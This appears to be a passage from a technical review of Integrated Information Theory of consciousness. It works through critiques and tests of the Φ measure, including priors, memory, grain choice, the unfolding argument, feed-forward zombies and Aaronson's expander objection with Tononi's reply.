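Mayner and colleagues weight all states equally so that how often each state happens to occur does not bias the analysis of a system's causal power. Barrett and Mediano, two critics of the theory, argue that the uniform distribution is the only prior IIT can use, because any other would depend on arbitrary information held by an observer. They reject observed frequencies because a system's statistics could change the moment a recording ends, so nobody can know whether it captured everything the system could do.

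The network ABC shows a related difficulty with using a system's long-run behavior. If ABC starts in state 000, it stays there, and from any other state it ends up alternating between 100 and 001. A stationary distribution, one that a further time step leaves unchanged, can therefore give 000 any probability from 0 to 1, and the gates don't determine which of these distributions to use.

However, equal weights are only as objective as the list of states they apply to. Suppose a system consists of 256 switches. If every pattern of switches is equally likely, the probability that between 112 and 144 of them are on is about 96%. If we describe the system only by how many switches are on, and make the 257 possible counts equally likely, that probability is about 13%. The two priors give different results even though neither uses any observer's records.

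### A test on a model magnet

Miguel Aguilera and Ezequiel Di Paolo studied integration in very large systems in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*. They used a kinetic Ising model, a simplified picture of a magnet. It has N units, each in state +1 or −1, which all update at the same time. If m is the average of their current states, each unit independently takes the state +1 at the next step with probability

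Pr(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Jm))

where J is the strength of the coupling between units. Since the units update independently given the current state, the model satisfies conditional independence.

In an infinitely large system, the average after one step is tanh(Jm). If J is below 1, the average shrinks to zero over many steps, leaving half of the units in each state. If J is above 1, one state gains a lasting majority of the units, 75% when J is 1.1 and 93% when J is 1.5. J = 1 is the critical point, where the magnet passes from disorder to order and is most sensitive to small changes in the coupling.

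Aguilera and Di Paolo calculated φ for the effect of the whole system after many time steps. The least damaging partition isolates a single unit. In a huge system this is equivalent to lowering the coupling J very slightly, so φ measures how sensitive the magnet is to J. Just above the critical point, φ is roughly 0.43/√(J − 1), which is about 4 when J is 1.01 and about 43 when J is 1.0001, and it grows without limit as J approaches 1. Below the critical point, where the magnet is disordered, φ is zero because the units of an infinite system behave independently.

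That paper leaves out causes and Φ. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* (Aguilera, 2019) extended the analysis to causes and to finite systems, and tested IIT 3.0's rules against alternatives. To make the calculation feasible, Aguilera used each mechanism's own units as its purview and considered only partitions that isolate one unit, which make the least difference in a large uniform system.

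| Rule | Result under IIT 3.0's rule | Result under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in cut connections, over several steps | Noise at the first step only: φ peaks in the ordered phase and shrinks as the time span grows | Noise at every step: φ grows around J = 1 |
| Prior over past states | Uniform: φ for causes stays high deep in the ordered phase | Stationary: φ for causes peaks near J = 1, as it does for effects |
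| Units outside the mechanism but inside the system | Independent noise: the peak moves to a higher J | Normal operation: the peak stays near J = 1 |
| Units outside the system | Fixed: φ has only a limited peak, in the ordered phase | Normal operation: the peak stays near J = 1 |

IIT 3.0 covers a single time step. The first row extends it to several steps by treating them as one long step, so the noise enters only once and the magnet then has time to recover. Aguilera kept each change in later tests, so the results for the environment, for example, also include the stationary prior and noise at every step.

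The prior's influence is clear at J = 1.5, where the majority typically includes about 238 of 256 units. In a magnet that has settled down, about 238 units would also have agreed one step earlier. But in IIT 3.0 all past patterns are equally likely beforehand, so the most probable earlier majority is only about 182, because far more patterns have a majority of 182 than of 238. If all counts of units in each state were equally likely instead, the most probable earlier majority would be about 238. The cause repertoire therefore describes a much less ordered past than the magnet had, while the effect repertoire starts from the ordered present. This helps explain a difference between causes and effects that Aguilera considers strange in a uniform system whose behaviour isn't changing.

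In these tests, the mechanism contained three quarters of the units and the environment contained the rest. If the environment's units are noise, their signals average out to zero, so each unit in the mechanism is subject to only three quarters of the coupling. In a very large system, the transition then occurs when 3J/4 = 1, or J = 4/3. If the environment's units are fixed, they act like a constant external magnetic field. They bias the mechanism towards one state from the start, so there is no longer a transition between disorder and order.

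Aguilera calculated Φ only after making all these changes, so there is no earlier value to compare it with. Φ rose rapidly with size for every value of J, because a system of N units has 2^N − 1 mechanisms. When Φ was divided by this number, it grew fastest around the critical point, and more sharply than φ. With 128 units, about 98% of Φ came from mechanisms that the cut affected directly. Because Φ behaved much like an amplified φ, Aguilera asks for a better justification of the second level of the calculation. He acknowledges, however, that the two could differ more in less uniform systems.

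Aguilera concludes that cause repertoires should use the system's real distribution of past states, and that the analysis should let the environment operate normally. On this view, the physical basis of consciousness might sometimes extend beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings. These conclusions assume that a good measure of integration should single out the critical point. Aguilera concedes that critical dynamics alone don't justify this assumption, because IIT is about causal constraints, and relies instead on the magnet's extreme sensitivity at that point. A defender of IIT can reply that the units of a strongly coupled magnet constrain one another whether or not the magnet is near a transition. The test shows how much the definitions matter in a large system, but it counts against IIT 3.0 only if one accepts Aguilera's assumption.

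Another of Aguilera's results doesn't depend on that premise. A region A was strongly coupled to an environment E. The units in A influenced one another, but the units in E did not. A alone had a higher φ than A and E together when there were 8 or 16 units in total, but a lower φ when there were 64 or 128. Using a small model can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which system is most integrated, even if the rules are the same at every size.

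### Unbounded states and memory

Barrett and Mediano object that IIT 3.0 is undefined for many physical systems. The theory derives its repertoires from the transition probabilities and a uniform distribution over earlier states, and either can be undefined.

A uniform distribution requires a finite set of states or a continuous range with definite ends. If k states are equally likely, each has probability 1/k, which tends to zero as k grows. No distribution can therefore give every whole number the same probability, or spread probability evenly along an endless line. Barrett and Mediano give the example of the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no precise absolute limits. We could impose limits that the voltage will never reach in practice, but the repertoires would then depend on the limits we chose.

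The transition probabilities require the system to be *Markovian*, meaning that its present state contains everything about its history that is relevant to its future. Barrett and Mediano use a random walk to illustrate the problem, in which a number S goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. A binary element X is on whenever S is above some threshold.

Suppose X has just turned on. S must be exactly one unit above the threshold, so X has a 1/2 chance of staying on. If it does, S is then two units above the threshold, and X is certain to stay on at the next step. X therefore has no single transition probability when it is on, and filling in its row in the table requires a distribution for S.

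A uniform distribution for S would resolve this, but S is unbounded, so it has no uniform distribution. If we allow only the k values just above the threshold, X stays on with probability 1 − 1/(2k), because it can turn off only from the lowest value. This probability is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.95 when k is 10 and 0.995 when k is 100. It approaches 1 as k increases, which would mean that X never turns off, although a random walk of this kind is certain to cross the threshold again eventually. Making S itself the element would remove the memory but bring back the unbounded set of states.

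Barrett and Mediano consider giving equal weight to all possible histories instead of all possible present states. The calculation might then converge as the histories get longer, but they point out that this isn't guaranteed and doesn't happen for systems like the random walk. They suggest that the only complete solution may be to define consciousness by the structure of a system's state at a single instant, without reference to past or future states. That would be a very different theory, because its formula would no longer include causes and effects.

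### Kleiner and Tull's extensions

Kleiner and Tull respond to both objections in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*. For continuous time and systems with memory, they replace the transition table with trajectories. To find a mechanism's effect, they fix its state at time 0, average over all states of the other elements, and follow the system to time t to get the purview's distribution. The rest of the IIT algorithm stays the same.

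This leaves the choice of t open. When time is discrete, the obvious choice is the next step. For continuous time, Kleiner and Tull mention a fixed interval and rates of change at time 0, but they prefer the limits as t goes to plus or minus infinity, if these exist. For ABC in state 100 the limit doesn't exist, because the network alternates forever. If each gate gave the wrong output one time in ten, the limit would exist but would be the same for every starting state, so no mechanism would have any effect and Φ would be zero. A fixed interval avoids both problems, but someone has to choose its length.

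Barrett and colleagues also deny that trajectories solve the problem of memory. IIT requires calculating how one part of a system will evolve when the state of another part is unknown. Assigning probabilities to the other part's present states isn't enough if its future also depends on its past. Kleiner and Tull assume that a physical state determines its own trajectory, which is true of S in the random walk but not of X.

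For unbounded states, Kleiner and Tull use a uniform measure, such as length along a line, whose total doesn't have to be 1. An average over the whole line could be infinite, so they average over a "sufficiently large" neighbourhood of the current state. In the random walk, the size of the neighbourhood takes the place of k, so the result could be 0.5, 0.95 or 0.995.

The choice of variable matters too. If a voltage is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, it is below 1/2 with probability 1/2. If we describe the same circuit by its power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage, and make all powers in the range equally likely, the voltage is below 1/2 with probability 1/4. Kleiner and Tull hold that all the relevant physical theories come with a standard uniform measure, which would settle the choice of variable but not the size of the neighbourhood. They aim to show that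 one can change how repertoires are defined while leaving the rest of the theory intact, and they don't consider their definitions satisfactory as a general version of IIT.

### Maximising over grains

Every calculation so far has assumed a *grain*, which is a choice of elements, time step and the states each element can have. A description of a patch of brain tissue could use molecules, neurons or groups of neurons as its elements, time steps of a microsecond or a tenth of a second, and two voltage levels or a hundred as the states. To keep this choice independent of observers, IIT requires calculating Φ for every grain and selecting the grain with the highest value. Φ for each grain is still the minimum over cuts, so the final value is the largest of these minima.

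For the pair of elements that copy each other, Φ depends on the time step. With a step of one or three updates, each element takes on the other's earlier state, and Φ is 1. With a step of two updates, each element returns to its own earlier state, so nothing connects the two and Φ is zero. Because the one-step and three-step descriptions tie, maximizing Φ doesn't pick out a single time step.

The choice of states is also a problem. Barrett and Mediano point out that someone would have to prove that Φ has an upper bound over all grains. Suppose A and B are voltages between 0 and 1 that copy each other exactly. We divide the range into k levels, and both voltages are in the lowest. If the distance between two levels is the number of steps between them, each element has a φ of (k − 1)/2 and the pair has a Φ of (k − 1)². Φ is then 1 for two levels, 81 for ten and 9,801 for a hundred, and it has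 no maximum because finer levels always increase it.

Making all levels equally far apart keeps Φ finite but doesn't produce a maximum either. For k levels, Φ is then 4(1 − 1/k)², which is 1 for two levels and 3.24 for ten. It approaches 4 as the levels get finer but never reaches it, so no grain has the highest Φ, and the rule that should make the grain objective doesn't select one in this example.

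Barrett and Mediano accept that a physical system might have a grain with the highest Φ even if nobody could ever find it among infinitely many. But defining Φ as the maximum over all grains makes the problem of memory worse, because a single grain with memory is enough to leave Φ undefined. A defender of the theory could exclude such grains from the search, as PyPhi excludes tables that violate conditional independence, but would then have to show that brains have suitable grains left.

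### The 2026 restatement

Albantakis and colleagues state that the postulates of IIT 4.0 apply in principle to any system of units in a state. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued that the algorithm in IIT 3.0 or 4.0 is not well defined for real physical systems, and that nobody has computed it for one. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Albantakis and colleagues start with a given set of units, while Barrett and colleagues start with a patch of matter and ask which units it consists of.

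Barrett and colleagues combine the objections about memory and continuous states with the problem of grains. Researchers have applied the algorithm to small sets of binary units that they implicitly treat as indivisible, but a neuron can be divided into smaller and smaller parts, down to individual particles. Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has investigated how to maximise over grains. They conclude that the algorithm gives no output for a brain, since brain dynamics have memory at the grains that modellers typically use.

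Barrett and colleagues also object when researchers describe measures used on brain data as approximations to Φ. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path because physicists can also calculate the path with Einstein's theory and put a limit on the difference. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for standard of living, since no formula connects the two. They consider the perturbational complexity index, the best-known measure inspired by IIT, to be a proxy too. Researchers obtain it by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring how varied the electrical response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. These results are valuable, but other theories of consciousness can explain them too.

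Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether a revision of IIT could solve these problems, but they favour a version based on continuous fields, such as the electromagnetic field in the brain. Barrett and Mediano had argued that a formula for fields would make the search over grains unnecessary, but nobody has yet produced one.

### Three simulated neurons

Researchers who want a value of Φ in the meantime choose a grain themselves. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* (Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski, March 2026) applies IIT 3.0 to three simulated neurons. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals as a voltage, which leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The neurons' thresholds make them behave like the OR, AND and XOR gates of ABC.

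If the voltage leaks away completely within one time step, the neurons are equivalent to the gates, and Danilczuk and colleagues reproduced the known results, including a Φ of 1.92 for state 100. They then slowed the leak and varied the connection strength from 0 to 100 millivolts (mV) per signal. Φ was zero up to 25 mV and at 100 mV, and mostly positive between those values. For the stronger connections within that range, the average Φ tended to rise as the leak slowed. Activity did not reliably predict Φ. For example, the network stays silent forever in state 000, yet with the original gates its Φ is 0.67.

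To build the transition table, Danilczuk and colleagues recorded each neuron as 1 when it fired and 0 otherwise. They started the network once in each of its eight states, ran it for 200 steps, and counted the transitions. This gives the correct table for the pure gates, but with a slower leak, leftover voltage affects what happens next, and the binary states don't record it. Suppose half of the voltage leaks away at each step, each signal adds 37.5 mV, and the OR neuron fires at 50 mV. A signal that arrives when the neuron is at rest raises it to 37.5 mV, which is too low for it to fire. A second signal at the next step brings it to 18.75 + 37.5 = 56.25 mV, so it fires, even though it was recorded as 0 before both signals.

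Danilczuk and colleagues acknowledge that their binary states may break the Markov property. A deterministic network's transition table should contain only 0s and 1s, but theirs contain fractions, which is a sign of the problem. These fractions depend on which voltages the network passed through during the runs. The uniform prior was meant to keep the analysis from depending on which states a system tends to visit, but here the transition table reintroduces that dependence. Danilczuk and colleagues also describe conditional independence as independence from past states, which is actually the Markov property. IIT requires both, and a table can satisfy one without the other.

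The study also tested noise by sending random spikes to the OR neuron, on average once every three steps. If the source of the spikes counted as a fourth element, Φ was always zero, because the source receives no signals from the network. If it counted as part of the neuron, Φ changed by up to 420% for particular settings, with more decreases than increases, but its average over all settings changed little. The same physical noise can therefore reduce Φ to zero or leave it positive, depending on how the modeller defines the elements.

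### Local circuits in sleep

Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, applied IIT 4.0 to recordings from real neurons. People report dreams least often from NREM sleep, while vivid dreams are typical of REM sleep. IIT predicts that Φ falls in NREM sleep. Other laboratories had recorded the data, with an average of 78 neurons per session from the primary visual cortex of 19 mice and 42 per session from the frontal cortex of 11 rats.

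Onoda grouped the neurons into four elements, either by cortical layer (in the mice) or at random. An element was on if any of its neurons fired within a time window, and the windows ranged from 10 to 300 milliseconds. Onoda counted the observed transitions between the 16 possible states to fill a 16 × 16 table for each of waking, NREM and REM. Onoda then used PyPhi to calculate Φ for every state and averaged the values, weighted by how often each state occurred.

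In the visual cortex, Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds, and at that scale it was lower in NREM sleep than in waking. It fell most during periods when all the neurons went quiet, which lasted 175 milliseconds on average. Shuffling the order of the states brought Φ close to zero, so the result depends on the transitions between states and not only on how common each state is.

Neurons also fire less in NREM sleep, which could lower Φ by itself. Onoda therefore deleted spikes at random until the firing rates were equal, then recalculated Φ.

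| Region and window | Original data | Equal firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex, 50 ms | NREM lower than waking | NREM not significantly different from waking; REM lower than waking |
| Frontal cortex, 240–280 ms | NREM lower than waking and REM | NREM lower than waking and REM |

The results for the visual cortex fit the prediction poorly, because with equal firing rates the significant fall in Φ occurs in REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams. The frontal results fit better, but the difference between NREM and waking is weak (p = 0.049 before correction for multiple comparisons). With windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ in the frontal cortex was higher in NREM than in waking or REM.

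Onoda sees the peak at 50 milliseconds as support for IIT's claim that consciousness has a definite time scale, and notes that rodents combine visual signals over about 30 milliseconds. In the waking frontal cortex, however, Φ was still rising at 300 milliseconds, the longest window in the study, so the time scale at which it peaks there is unknown. The study varied only the length of the window and kept the number of elements fixed at four.

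Onoda reports no test of the Markov property or of conditional independence, and there are reasons to doubt that either holds. A window in which one neuron fired once counts the same as a window in which every neuron fired repeatedly, though the two probably have different effects. Neurons outside the recording can drive several layers at once, as the hidden coin did with X and Y. Because nobody set the neurons' states, the table contains correlations that interventions might not reproduce. The study shows that the statistics of these circuits change in sleep in a way that PyPhi's output reflects, but that output is a proxy for Φ by the standard of Barrett and colleagues.

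### The cost of computing Φ

Both studies used very few elements because the time needed for the calculation grows so fast. The numbers of states, candidate systems, mechanisms, purviews and partitions all increase exponentially with the number of elements n. Mayner and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes time of order n × 53^n, so each extra element multiplies the time by more than 53. In 2018 they put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 elements.

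They timed PyPhi on rings of noisy majority gates, using 32 processor cores, with and without the "cut one" shortcut.

| Gates | Full calculation | With "cut one" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second | about 1 second |
| 5 | about 16 seconds | about 12 seconds |
| 7 | about 2.75 hours | about 0.63 hours |

Going from five gates to seven multiplied the computation time by about 600, whereas the formula implies a factor of nearly 4,000. PyPhi saves time when many connections are missing, as in a ring, so the computation time depends heavily on the network. If we scaled the time for seven gates by the formula, ten gates would take 67 years. The limit of 10 to 12 elements is therefore realistic only for networks whose structure lets PyPhi save a lot of time.

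Faster computers have not changed the typical size of these studies much. Onoda notes that earlier research on Φ usually used four or five elements. To reduce computing time for the rat data, Onoda increased the time window in steps of 20 milliseconds instead of 10. Aguilera could analyse 256 units only because they were interchangeable, so the calculation had to distinguish 257 counts instead of 2^256 patterns. This simplification does not work for a network of neurons with different connections.

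## Feed-forward and simple systems: disputed verdicts

In a feed-forward system, no signal returns to the element that sent it. Such a system always has a Φ of zero, because some cut severs none of its connections. Two elements that copy each other have a Φ of 1. IIT 3.0 therefore implies that some systems with very complicated behaviour are not conscious, and that some systems that do almost nothing are. Critics object to both results.

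### How to unfold a loop

Oizumi and colleagues illustrate the first result with two networks that behave alike. One is recurrent, meaning that its connections form loops. In the state shown, its complex has a Φ of 0.76 and 17 concepts. The other is feed-forward, so its Φ is zero, but it gives the same outputs for at least four time steps, across all 9^4 = 6,561 sequences of the nine possible inputs. Oizumi and colleagues call the feed-forward network a zombie, the philosophers' term for something that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experience.

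The second network comes from *unfolding* the first in time. A loop lets an element's past state influence its later behavior. Unfolding produces the same influence by passing each state down a chain of extra elements, one for each time step of memory the network needs. Elements further along the chain can combine states from different times, but none sends a signal backwards.

We can try this on a smaller system from the same paper, a light detector with two elements, D and P. D receives input from two outside lights and from P, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. P copies D, so once D has turned on, it is more sensitive to light two steps later. The unfolded version has three elements. D1 turns on if both lights are on, P1 copies D1, and D2 follows D's rule with P1 in place of P. If all the elements are off at the start, D2 matches D for four steps whatever the lights do,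 but they can differ at the fifth.

| Step | Lights on just before | D | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | on | on |
| 2 | 0 | off | off |
| 3 | 1 | on | on |
| 4 | 0 | off | off |
| 5 | 1 | on | off |

At step 5, D still depends on the first flash, whose effect has gone round the loop twice. D2 doesn't, because its chain is too short. Two more elements would extend the match to six steps, so the feed-forward version needs more elements to reproduce longer behaviour. Oizumi and colleagues think this is why evolution would favour integrated brains, which need fewer elements and less wiring. They also conclude that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is conscious, because how the system produces the behaviour also matters.

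### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, start from the same mathematical fact and turn it against IIT. Their target is any theory that identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts interact. The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of their experience.
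2. For any recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Brain activity can't serve as an indicator of consciousness in advance, because its relation to consciousness is what we are trying to find out.

The conclusion is that the theory is false if its proponents accept that unfolded networks can be conscious, and outside science if they insist that these networks are unconscious even though no experiment could reveal the difference.

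Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent, sound-processing part of a patient's brain with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that they enjoy the sound of the rain. Proponents of IIT must either accept that the patient hears as before or claim that the patient's experience has changed in a way the patient could never report.

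The argument also works in the other direction. To give a feed-forward network a high Φ, one can insert a recurrent network with a high Φ between two of its layers, then add layers that undo the insert's effect on the signal. The network's behaviour stays the same, but the insert is now a complex. With the right insert, the system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it smells ham.

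Two details of the argument against IIT need correcting, but the corrections don't change its conclusion. Premise 2 holds only for a limited time if the recurrent system has lasting memory, as D does, but experiments and lifetimes are limited too. Doerig and colleagues also write that recurrent systems always have positive Φ, but two XOR gates that each receive both gates' states are a counterexample. The argument only needs some recurrent systems to have positive Φ.

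### Twins with matching internal states

In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) present feed-forward equivalents that have exactly as many states as the original systems. These rule out a reply that a defender of IIT could otherwise make, that Φ measures something real about efficiency because an unfolded network is usually much larger than the original. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem in automata theory guarantees a feed-forward equivalent for every finite automaton, but the equivalent may need extra states. A one-to-one match is possible when the states fall into nested groups, so that all the states in one group lead to states in a single group.

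The pair of elements that copy each other is a simple case. If A and B agree now, they will keep agreeing, and if they differ, they will keep differing. Let X be on when A and B differ, and let Y be A's state. Then X never changes, and Y flips at every step if X is on.

| AB now | AB next | XY now | XY next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

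Each state of AB has one counterpart in XY, and the counterparts follow one another in the same order. But Y has no influence on X, so Φ is zero for XY, while it is 1 for AB. Hanson and Walker conclude that the "conscious" system AB differs from XY only in how its states are labeled. They propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to all systems with the same state-transition diagram.

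The result is zero partly because version 3.0 does not allow a single element to be a complex. X acts on itself, so it could be a complex on its own in version 4.0.

### Which premise each reply rejects

The 2014 paper replies that IIT is about structure, not function. It accepts all of premise 2 and most of premise 3, and takes the second side of the dilemma, that the twin is unconscious however it behaves. But it denies that this claim is outside science just because no input-output experiment can show it. That denial works only if there is some other kind of evidence.

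SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence that tries to supply it. The defenders say the unfolding argument assumes a behaviourist or functionalist view. They would amend premise 3 so that two such systems are indistinguishable *except for consciousness*. They reject premise 4 because they consider it fair to use what we know about a person's internal structure when comparing the person with a black box. They also reject the part of premise 1 that makes reports the only starting point, since they build the theory on experience itself.

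Premise 4 is the weakest of the four. Researchers can check a brain measure against reports from people who can give them, then use it on patients who can't. Dropping the premise makes IIT testable in humans, but it doesn't settle the twin's case. The twin gives the same reports as the original, so anyone who calibrated a measure on both would have to count both as conscious.

The premises also count against too many theories. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory, on which a brain is conscious of whatever information it broadcasts widely to its parts, because an unfolded network can still broadcast. But a huge table listing the right output for every sequence of inputs would behave identically and broadcast nothing. Global workspace theory would then face the same dilemma, as would almost any theory in which it matters what happens between input and output.

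Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable, so that consciousness has no causal power and we can't trust reports about it. They argue that accepting IIT therefore means rejecting its axioms, which are based on such reports. This seems too quick, because my report that I am in pain may well depend on the complex in my brain, even if another system could produce the same words differently. But IIT still faces a difficulty, since a feed-forward twin of Tononi would endorse the axioms just as firmly, so firm conviction can't be what makes them certain.

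*Causal Composition*, by Albantakis and Tononi, bears on Hanson and Walker's case instead. It examines all 40,320 reversible systems of three binary elements, meaning those in which every state has exactly one predecessor. Of these, 5,040 cycle through all eight states. Their transition diagrams are identical apart from the labels, and the present state of each system fully determines the next. Yet they differ in how much their subsets of elements specify about one another, and in some of them integration is zero. Running a reversible system backwards changes at least one of these quantities in more than half of cases.

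Albantakis and Tononi think this is correct. An observer who knows the whole system's state can work out the state of any part, but from the system's own perspective that information exists only if some mechanism specifies it. They can therefore accept Hanson and Walker's mathematics and reject the demand that Φ depend only on the transition diagram. None of this contradicts a premise of the unfolding argument.

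The paper uses a simplified Φ that omits the exclusion postulate and the EMD, but the same thing happens in version 3.0. In an ordinary three-bit binary counter, the lowest digit flips at every step, and each higher digit flips when all the digits below it are 1. No digit depends on a higher one, so Φ is zero. The three-bit counter in the earlier list of systems with ties has a Φ of 1.72, so it must encode its counts in some other way. These results establish that twins can differ in structure, but whether that difference matters for consciousness is disputed.

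### The light detector's experience

The opposite complaint is that IIT finds consciousness where there is none. In the photodiode, D and P copy each other when exactly one light is on, so the pair has two concepts and a Φ of 1. Oizumi and colleagues call it "minimally conscious" but don't think it experiences light, because each element's concept is only about the other element. A thermometer with the same two mechanisms would have the same experience, which they describe as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the photodiode's consciousness "virtually negligible".

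The definitions have two odder consequences. First, the detector is conscious only when exactly one light is on. If both are on, D will turn on whatever P does, and if neither is on, D will stay off, so in both cases P has no influence on D and Φ is zero. Second, the detector's Φ of 1 is higher than the 0.76 of the recurrent network with 17 concepts, so IIT 3.0 implies that the two-element detector is more conscious than the network. Even for someone with no intuitions about light detectors, this is awkward to reconcile with calling the detector "minimally conscious".

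### Aaronson's error-correcting code

In the May 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that IIT makes some simple devices far more conscious than people. He wouldn't mind if such devices were only slightly conscious.

His example has n elements, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime much larger than n. Each update multiplies the list of numbers by a *Vandermonde matrix*. This amounts to treating the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replacing them with the polynomial's values at n points, keeping only remainders after division by p. DVD players use similar arithmetic to correct errors. Every part of the output depends as strongly as possible on every part of the input.

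The Φ in this calculation is close to that of the 2004 version of the theory, not version 3.0, and it involves no concepts or causes. Aaronson splits the system into parts A and B, randomises A, and measures the entropy (uncertainty) of B's next state. He does the same from B to A and adds the two results. He chooses the split for which this sum, divided by the size of the smaller part, is lowest. Φ is the undivided sum for that split.

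By this measure, all splits of the Vandermonde system tie, and the sum before normalization can be anything from 2 log2 p to n log2 p. He breaks the tie by using only half of the matrix's rows, each twice. Φ is then (n/2) log2 p, half the system's total information content. He notes the irony that making the system less integrated gave it a definite, large Φ.

A single multiplication is also feed-forward. Aaronson's answer is to apply the matrix again and again, so that each output becomes the next input.

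Does the result carry over to version 3.0? For the original matrix, we can work it out, if we count any two different values of an element as one unit apart:

1. Each element's next value depends on all n elements. If even one of them is noise, the next value is completely random. Only the mechanism consisting of all n elements therefore has any effect, so there is at most one concept.
2. That mechanism determines the whole next state. The least damaging partition disconnects one element of the purview, which gives an effect φ of 1 − 1/p. The cause φ is n times as large, so the concept's φ is 1 − 1/p.
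3. The concept specifies all n elements in both the past and the future, so its distance from the null concept is 2n(1 − 1/p).
4. Any cut makes at least one element's next value random. That element's state then carries no information about the past, so disconnecting it from the mechanism's cause changes nothing. The cause φ falls to zero and the concept disappears.

Φ is therefore 2n(1 − 1/p)², or almost 2n. All the effect purviews tie, and choosing the smallest would instead give a Φ of about n + 1. With 1,000 elements, Φ is nearly 2,000, compared with 1.92 for ABC. A ring of 1,000 elements that each copy their neighbour has a Φ of only about 4. Aaronson's conclusion still holds under the changed formula, and the system with a Φ of nearly 2,000 has a single concept.

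### Tononi's reply

Tononi sent a 14-page response, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that the calculation didn't use version 3.0, but he didn't rely on this. He accepted that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious if it were wired as an *expander graph*, in which every group of gates has connections to many others, and added that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be too. Aaronson estimates that Φ for such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, while Φ for a single line of gates is tiny at any length.

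Tononi argues that common sense has often been wrong, as it was about the Sun going round the Earth, and that the test should be established facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex about 16 billion, yet removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Tononi also argues that even the experience of looking at a blank wall is full of structure, since every point has a position relative to every other, and that a grid has the right causal relations to specify that structure.

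Aaronson answers that clear cases give a word its meaning. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water is colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer. He also sees a double standard, because if we can't use intuition to conclude that a grid is unconscious, we can't use it to conclude that the cerebellum is unconscious either. As for the wall, a rope looks structured too, but IIT assigns almost no integrated information to a line of gates.

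The cerebellum argument is strong, but patients who lose their cerebellum can report only that they are still conscious, not whether the cerebellum had experiences of its own. IIT 3.0 even suggests that it might have. Oizumi and colleagues model this kind of wiring with six gates, which break up into three small complexes. The clinical evidence therefore supports IIT's account of which parts of the brain belong to the main complex, but doesn't settle whether a grid is conscious. The wall argument may explain why a grid would experience space, if it experiences anything.

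### The measure and the identity

Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, separates the claim that Φ measures integrated information from the claim that systems with integrated information are the conscious ones. If the first is false, the second might still be true with a better measure. The light detector that outranks a network with 17 concepts is a problem for the first claim. The trick with the repeated rows is also a problem for that claim, but only under the older formula.

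Barrett and colleagues treat the grid as a problem of this kind. They agree that Φ grows without limit in a grid of inactive gates, but deny that this means a great deal of consciousness, because the grid's state never changes and its experience would be of empty space. They would describe consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary over time and how complex they are. They conclude that grids count against Φ as a measure of the level of consciousness but don't refute the rest of IIT. The Vandermonde system is harder to dismiss as static, since its state can keep changing, but with one concept it would still score very low for complexity. This revision is sensible, but it gives up the 2014 claim that Φ is the quantity of experience. It also leaves the grid with some experience, which many critics will still find hard to believe.

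A new formula of this sort would not answer the unfolding argument, which applies to any measure that depends on how a system is wired. Hanson and Walker's criterion goes further. AB and XY have the same transition diagram, so a measure that satisfied the criterion could not depend on which elements a system has, and therefore could not use cuts, which are made between elements.
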